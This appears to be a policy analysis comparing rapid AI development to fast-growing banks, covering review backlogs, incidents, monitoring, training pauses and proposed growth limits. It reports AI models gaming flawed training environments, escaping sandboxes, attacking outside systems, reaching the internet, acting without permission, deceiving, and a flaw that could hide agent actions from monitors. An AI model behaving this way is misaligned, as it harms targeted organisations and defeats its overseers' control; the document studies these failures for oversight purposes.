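The best evidence that fast growth weakened a developer's checks is in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Developers train models partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that a program scores. If a task has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the automatic checks flagged, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could fix them.

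In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were fixed. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

This closely resembles a bank whose lending outgrows its loan officers, and the evidence is more direct than that in the bank studies. But it comes from one company's account of itself, which includes no earlier defect rate for comparison. If 10% of environments had always been flawed, faster production would have added more flawed environments without lowering average quality.

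It is less certain that these flaws contributed to the incidents. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with known loopholes. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several publicly available models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce such behaviour, but it used only flawed environments, which are a minority in normal training. When Anthropic later looked for the source of its models' biased reasoning, it found no single root cause, and the bias had not increased over the training runs.

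Security also fell behind. In early April, Anthropic's security team concluded that "exposure was growing faster than our defenses". The company's newest model, Claude Mythos, was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and staff were using so many agents that the usual ways of controlling access no longer worked well. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

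That effort failed to cover tests run by outside partners, where the July incidents were discovered. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally checked only a sample of records afterwards. It says weak internal security did not contribute to the incidents, because they happened on a partner's systems. So Anthropic's growth did outpace its defences, by its own account, but the known harm had a different source.

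Other gaps have little obvious connection with speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with those filters, until April 2026. METR measures faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, five months after the failure began. Growth may have increased the number of unfiltered chats, but it did not create the gap.

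Both companies also had better controls before the incidents. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI says its production safeguards would have classified its agents' behaviour as unsafe. Both companies had turned off such safeguards to measure what the models could do. The tests therefore needed other protection, and a slow-growing developer could also have failed to provide it.

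Outside reviewers have trouble keeping up too. METR published its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 5 November, 16 weeks after the cut-off date for the models it covered. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had by then finished training two more internal models, one in August or September and one in September or October. If a review takes four months and a new model appears every two, reviewers will stay about two models behind.

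Public releases have come almost as quickly. Todd says that Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. Figures on safety staff over the same period would help show whether testing kept pace. The transfer of 150 engineers shows that a developer can strengthen its checks quickly, but because the transfer was temporary, it is weak evidence of staffing over several years.

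### Harm that nobody has found yet

New bank loans take time to go bad, so early results look better than they should. Flaws in an AI model's training can also take time to show. OpenAI trained its research model during the weeks when agents had access to the improvised message board and the internet. In July, after OpenAI had closed that board, the model's agents built a new one.

Failing to notice harm that has already happened causes a longer delay. The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. The January incident took about seven months to find. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

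A developer's incident record can therefore appear clean during rapid growth because nobody has looked for incidents. Anthropic's tests before release didn't warn of misbehaviour this severe either. A clean record resembles the low bad-loan ratio of a growing bank, but borrowers have to make payments on fixed dates, so most bad loans are eventually discovered, while an unnoticed break-in may never be. Without a regular delay between incidents and their discovery, a supervisor wouldn't know how long to wait before treating a fast-growing developer as safe.

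### Newer models are not clearly worse

According to the selection explanation, a growing bank's new loans are worse than its old ones. The evidence on AI models suggests the opposite, that newer models behave better than older ones. Anthropic recreated the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems and tested several models on it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

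Running the same test on successive models allows a like-for-like comparison, which the bank studies lacked. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so they might behave differently on a real network. A drop from 80% to 30% in the rate of harmful actions would also not reduce their number if agents met such situations 2.7 times as often.

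Lenders face a winner's curse because applicants refused by one bank can apply to another. The parallel with people who misuse AI is more direct. If one developer refuses them, they can try another, and a company that grows by being more permissive would attract more of them. The 2026 incidents began in cybersecurity tests, not with people misusing a model, so they provide no evidence on whether this happens.

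### Optimism inside and outside

Developers have sometimes judged their own risks too favourably. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too vaguely worded to show much about overall risk. METR later found that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

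Outsiders also underestimated the speed of AI development. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. Bank analysts were slow to see trouble at fast-growing banks, but the AI forecasters were wrong about the growth itself. Their error doesn't show that they also underestimated the harm.

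Some estimates of how much AI raises productivity may be too high. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimates that the company's overall pace has only about doubled. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That warning is weak evidence of what managers expect, because companies going public routinely list every risk they can identify.

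### Money that keeps arriving

AI developers have a counterpart to a bank's easy funding. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, when it disclosed its incidents. That was slow for Anthropic, but thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to how its models compared with rivals' in practice, not to customers leaving over safety.

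Unlike most bank depositors, who are insured, Anthropic's investors bear their own losses. Shareholders also can't demand their money back from the company after bad news, as depositors can, so nothing like a bank run would force an AI developer to stop.

Anthropic's spending commitments may push it to keep growing. It has agreed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by thezvi's estimate. Many of these costs are fixed while revenue depends on use, so slower growth could leave it short of cash, according to the prospectus as reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Waiting for safety checks to catch up would be expensive for a developer in that position. There is no direct evidence that this pressure affected the tests that went wrong.

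### Years for a bank, weeks for a developer

Banks that grow fast typically run into trouble three to five years later. The AI incidents came much sooner after any acceleration that might have caused them, although the interval depends on the starting date. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The first known incident involving one of its models came about three months later, in January.

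That leaves little time for a warning. In their simulations, Ho and colleagues needed two to three months of data to detect a doubling in the pace of progress, which would have used up most of the interval. METR published its estimate in November 2026, after all the incidents above. Outsiders also couldn't see part of the acceleration. As thezvi points out, one can argue from Anthropic's public models alone that the pace hasn't changed apart from a single jump with Mythos.

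October 2025 may be the wrong starting point. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration across the field around April 2024, about two years before the incidents. With so few events, a researcher could choose almost any delay and find an acceleration to match it.

The FDIC's three-and-a-half-month timetable for reviewing a flag would also be too slow. OpenAI's agents went from their first message to the Hugging Face break-in in two months. A useful system for AI would need figures every week or so and someone able to act on them within days. If trouble follows a signal this quickly, however, supervisors could learn within a year or two whether the signal works, whereas bank researchers had to wait for a whole credit cycle.

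### Why no statistical test is possible yet

Suppose there are six leading developers, three growing fast and three slowly, and exactly three of them have a serious incident. There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, so if growth had nothing to do with incidents, all three would still be fast growers one time in 20. Even this result, the strongest the sample could give, would only just reach the usual standard for statistical significance. If fewer developers had incidents, finding that all of them were fast growers would be much weaker evidence of a link.

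| Developers with an incident, out of six | Probability that all are fast growers by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 1 in 5 |
| 3 | 1 in 20 |

The chance of a perfect split by luck is higher than one in 20 if researchers can choose how to measure growth after seeing the incidents. If they try five unrelated measures, the chance that at least one splits perfectly is about 23%. Real measures overlap, so the chance would be lower than that, but still above 5%.

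A larger sample would help only if the effect is large. At banks, about 2.0% of the fastest growers fail within five years, compared with 1.2% of those in the middle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a researcher would need about 3,900 firms in each group. Even if 60% of fast-growing AI developers had a serious incident in a year, compared with 20% of slow ones, a researcher would need 20 to 25 developers in each group, and there aren't that many at the frontier.

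The groups would also differ in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic both count as fast growers by total compute, but they also build some of the most capable models, and both searched their records thoroughly after July. Any of these three differences could explain why their incidents are known.

### When acceleration is itself the hazard

The best argument for watching growth is that if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the acceleration could be dangerous in itself. This argument doesn't depend on the incidents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI and sees no clear obstacle to it continuing over the next year.

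Speed matters because safety measures take time to build:

progress before a safety measure is ready = pace of progress × time needed to build it.

Suppose capability normally rises by 14 points a year on the Epoch index and a new safety measure takes six months to prepare. At the normal pace, models would improve by 7 points before the measure is ready. METR says it would not be surprised if the true pace were as low as 1.3 times normal or as high as 3 times. At those speeds, models would improve by about 9 or 21 points in the same six months. On this view, growth deserves attention even if it doesn't predict incidents, just as growth at a weak bank increases the insurer's possible loss even if the new loans are sound.

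The argument assumes that safety work doesn't also speed up. If AI doubled the pace of progress but also halved the time needed to build safety measures, the gap between the two would stay the same. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much safety research is probably harder to specify, which suggests that AI will speed it up less.

METR's conclusions are also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR has changed its view of the possible obstacles several times and is not confident in its current one. But it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so a supervisor who watched only training compute would have missed it.

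### The level of capability and a shared boom

Critics of a growth signal can argue that what a model can do matters more than how quickly its developer improved it. Suppose a model needs a score of 150 on a capability test to break into a well-defended company. A developer whose models improve from 149 to 151 in a year then poses that danger, while a faster-growing developer whose models improve from 120 to 140 does not. Bank growth has no such threshold, since a bank can lose money on bad loans at any size.

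Anthropic's incidents don't fit a simple ranking by capability, though. Mythos 5 behaved worst. An internal model about as capable stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real, although Anthropic thinks this may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew was real. Capability probably determines how much damage a model could do, while training and test design have more influence on whether it tries.

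The other objection is that all the leading developers are growing at once, so none stands out, just as no bank stands out in a national lending boom. A measure of the whole field's growth would give a constant warning about all of them, without showing which developer's checks were failing.

The effects of growth and capability will be hard to separate among the leaders, because a developer that grows faster than its rivals also ends up with more capable models. Companies that are catching up offer a better test. If growth itself causes control failures, a fast-growing follower should have more of them than a slower-growing company with equally capable models. If only capability matters, the two should have about the same number.

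### Data that would decide the question

Researchers would first need a common definition of an incident and equally thorough searches at every developer. Otherwise, the companies that search hardest will appear the most dangerous. Researchers should also count near misses, because break-ins are rare. Six developers reporting every quarter for three years would give 72 observations, but reports from the same company would resemble one another, so they would carry less information than reports from 72 separate firms.

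Each developer would also have to report:

- growth in capability and compute, including models it hasn't released
- hours of agent activity, so that researchers can calculate incident rates
- the number of training environments and tests waiting for review, and how long reviews take
- the share of environments with flaws, by the month in which staff created them
- the dates on which each fault began, caused harm and came to light.

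Independent investigators would need to establish causes. METR wants investigations to show which safeguards were active and whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Researchers should also choose their growth measure and threshold before they see the results, so that they can't fit the signal to incidents that have already happened.

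It would be most useful to compare growth with the review backlog. If developers with long backlogs have more incidents, and knowing their growth as well doesn't help predict incidents better, supervisors should watch the backlog directly. Growth would be worth tracking separately if it rises early enough to show that a backlog is coming.

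## What would a limit on growth achieve in AI development?

A growth limit can be useful even if growth doesn't predict trouble. It stops a weak bank's assets from rising while the bank rebuilds its equity. A similar limit on an AI developer would have to hold capability roughly steady while staff repair the safeguards. Whether it could do so depends on which kind of growth it restricts.

### Freezing training compute

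Suppose a developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms make training three times as efficient, the rate in Anthropic's policy example. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If a rule freezes training compute, effective compute still grows threefold.

The effect on capability is smaller than the apparent cut of four-fifths. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so the freeze leaves ln 3 / ln 15, or 41%, of normal progress. The table shows the same calculation with Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains and MIRI's higher forecast.

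| Efficiency gain per year | Normal growth in effective compute | Growth during the freeze | Share of normal progress left | Time to make one normal year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 3× | 41% | 2.5 years |
| 10× | 50× | 10× | 59% | 1.7 years |
| 20× | 100× | 20× | 65% | 1.5 years |

In the earlier example of a safety measure that takes six months to build, models gained 7 points on the Epoch index before the measure was ready. With training compute frozen, they would gain about 3 points in the first row and between 4 and 5 in the other two. A freeze would therefore give developers extra time to build safety measures, but less of it if algorithms are improving quickly.

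The calculation assumes that a freeze doesn't change the pace of algorithmic progress, which is doubtful because researchers need compute to test new methods. If a rule froze all of a developer's compute and efficiency gains slowed from threefold to twofold a year, about a quarter of normal progress would remain. If the rule capped only the final training run, the developer could move the spare chips to experiments. If that raised efficiency gains to fivefold a year, 59% of normal progress would remain.

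The end of a freeze is also risky. A developer that kept buying chips for a year during the freeze could increase its training compute fivefold in one step when it ended, without building and studying the models in between. British banks' deposits jumped in a similar way when the corset ended.

### A waiting period for AI that improves AI

A compute freeze would also not stop AI from speeding up research, and METR considers that speedup the main cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law aimed at this problem (Amodei, 2026). It would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor without human involvement.

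Under the proposal, a developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models, during which a model cleared for internal use can still do safety and security research.

Suppose each new model needs a fixed amount of research by the previous one, and this research can't start until the wait ends. The table shows how many generations the developer could produce in a year.

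| Research needed per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The wait has its largest effect when AI makes research very fast. A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait allows at most 26. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait, and the developer could try to make each generation a bigger improvement.

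To check compliance with a waiting period, an evaluator would need to know when training finished, whether the model was a significant advance and what the developer used it for. No one would have to estimate effective compute.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026. The table covers the main cases except Anthropic's April halt to changes in its training environments. RL stands for reinforcement learning, and pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data.

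| What the company held back | For how long | What set it off | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Hugging Face break-in and concern about its Astra model | More secure environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The same | New safety and security requirements |
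| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Attacks on its own defences, then repairs |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, by its own account | Its own judgment of progress in January |

None of these pauses began because growth had passed a set limit, although OpenAI cited rapid progress in its research as one reason for urgency. Astra was the closest case to the bank ladder. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company never releases it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra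 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would slow development until it had those safeguards.

A threshold that OpenAI had set in advance therefore restricted the development of a model. But the threshold was set on a level rather than a rate of growth, and the company's leaders had the final say on which safeguards were enough.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company also changed its response to warnings. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, on-call staff had let a test continue after an alert about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers, which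 slows research slightly.

The September pause led to useful repairs. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems, and the agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. The exercise also uncovered a dangerous bug in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

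The summer pause did not prevent another incident. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, but by 20 September it had stopped training again because a research model used a configuration error to get online. That model may not have been part of the restarted run, but OpenAI's new controls were evidently incomplete.

In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

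The pauses were short, even given the pace of progress. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it rises by about 11% in two weeks and 37% in six. The companies also kept doing some of their work. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up for some, but by no means all, of its delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

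Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. This could matter more than the delay, because it shifts people from growth to fixing problems.

Holding back a release restricts growth much less. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it was more deceptive and more likely to act without permission than the previous model. But the company hoped to continue training the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

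### Conditions for resuming growth

The growth clause for weak banks sets three conditions for renewed growth. The first is an accepted capital plan, and OpenAI's closest equivalent is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases.

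During its September pause, OpenAI proposed applying the idea to training as well. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, training would pause automatically. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

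| Condition for a weak bank | Possible AI counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator has accepted its plan | Senior managers have accepted a safety case | An outside authority that can refuse |
| Growth fits the plan | Training stays within the limits that the safety case assumes | A simple total that outsiders can check |
| The capital ratio is rising | Safeguards improve faster than risk | An agreed measure of either one |

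The first gap would be the easiest to close. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block a model's training or deployment if its safeguards don't match its capability. A law could also require the safety case to state the run's maximum compute and which tools the model may use, so that embedded evaluators could check whether the developer had kept to those limits.

Finding an AI equivalent of a bank's ratio of equity to assets is harder. Equity and assets are both measured in dollars, and a dollar of equity absorbs a dollar of loss, but safeguards don't add up in this way. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same actions.

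OpenAI has suggested a measure for the other half of the ratio. It wants companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, as measured by perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

But perplexity doesn't measure safeguards, and it measures capability only imperfectly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code.

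OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on how well people can monitor the models, because more capable models have proved harder to monitor. This resembles the dilution of a bank's capital, since the same safeguard that was adequate for one model may be too weak for the next.

Regulators could get part of the benefit of a ratio by requiring each new model to do at least as well as the previous one on the same safety tests. GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. But a model that passes could still be more dangerous if its capability has risen more than its behaviour has improved. It might also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested.

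The bank clause also takes effect at a clear point, when a bank's capital ratio falls below the minimum. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, so each company decides when to restrict itself as well as when to resume.

### The case for pacing

In AI, "pacing" means slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. Employees of AI companies called for it in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (August 2026), Siegler compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down.

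Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make AI behave as intended.

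His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as some banks have supervisors working on site.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. OpenAI has also called for common standards, and its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

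Some critics think these steps are too small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites Reuters as noting that Anthropic's 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days the company wants the law to require. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that both companies kept releasing frontier models during the autumn.

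Others, including President Donald Trump and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reject any slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei doesn't say how to keep the regulator in check. He also argues that large companies would write the rules and use them to shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei's rules would spare most small firms because they would cover only companies at or near the frontier, but they could still raise costs for a company trying to catch up.

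Commercial motives are another reason for suspicion. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that an expensive race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, so slowing down doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. The rise doesn't reveal the company's motives, and a delay could improve safety even if it also helped sales.

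### Would rivals overtake?

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead without making the industry safer. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, but Google must have trained them earlier, so the releases are weak evidence of the delay's effect.

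This concern shaped company policy. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, early safety policies set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic had promised to pause even if its competitors didn't, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

In November, Anthropic delayed training without waiting for its rivals. Its policy allowed this but didn't require it. The delay shows that a company can slow down alone for some weeks, but not that it would do so for a year while losing customers. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

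A limit on all developers in a country would reduce this problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports, but Amodei argues that only a law can ensure every company complies.

A US law would still leave competition from China. Amodei estimates that the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, but he wants a slowdown to provide an extra year or two. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a US slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead, so he also wants to keep export controls on China and seek cooperation with it on AI safety. A US slowdown might also slow Chinese developers, to the extent that they learn from US models, but probably by less.

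### Would the work move elsewhere?

Developers could respond to a limit by growing in ways it doesn't cover, as British banks did under the corset. A cap on training compute would encourage them to improve post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, or to give models more time to reason before they answer. If the cap covered only large training runs, they could do more small ones.

A limit that covered total compute, the use of new models in research and agents' access to tools would be harder to avoid, but also more intrusive and expensive to check. Embedded evaluators could look for work that a company had moved outside the limit, but they couldn't see work that had moved to an unregulated company or another country.

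A limit still gains some time if a developer avoids it by switching to a slower method. But the limit could do harm if the new method is harder to monitor or can run on equipment that regulators don't track.

### What would people lose?

Slower development also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei, who supports pacing, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a limit delayed such cures by a year, people would die of diseases that could otherwise have been cured.

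Supporters of a limit can reply that a serious accident would also harm people, and might delay the benefits for longer than the limit would if governments then imposed much stricter rules. That argument depends on how likely an accident is and how far extra time would reduce the risk. Nobody can yet estimate either confidently. The weak bank is an easier case because its regulator can calculate how much more the insurer could lose if the bank grows.

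The benefits lost to a limit depend on its design. If it applies only to new frontier training, hospitals and laboratories can keep using existing models and lose only what the next model would have added during the delay. Anthropic's waiting period also exempts safety and security research. A similar exemption for medical research would preserve more of the benefit, but someone would have to check that the exempt research didn't also help build the next model.
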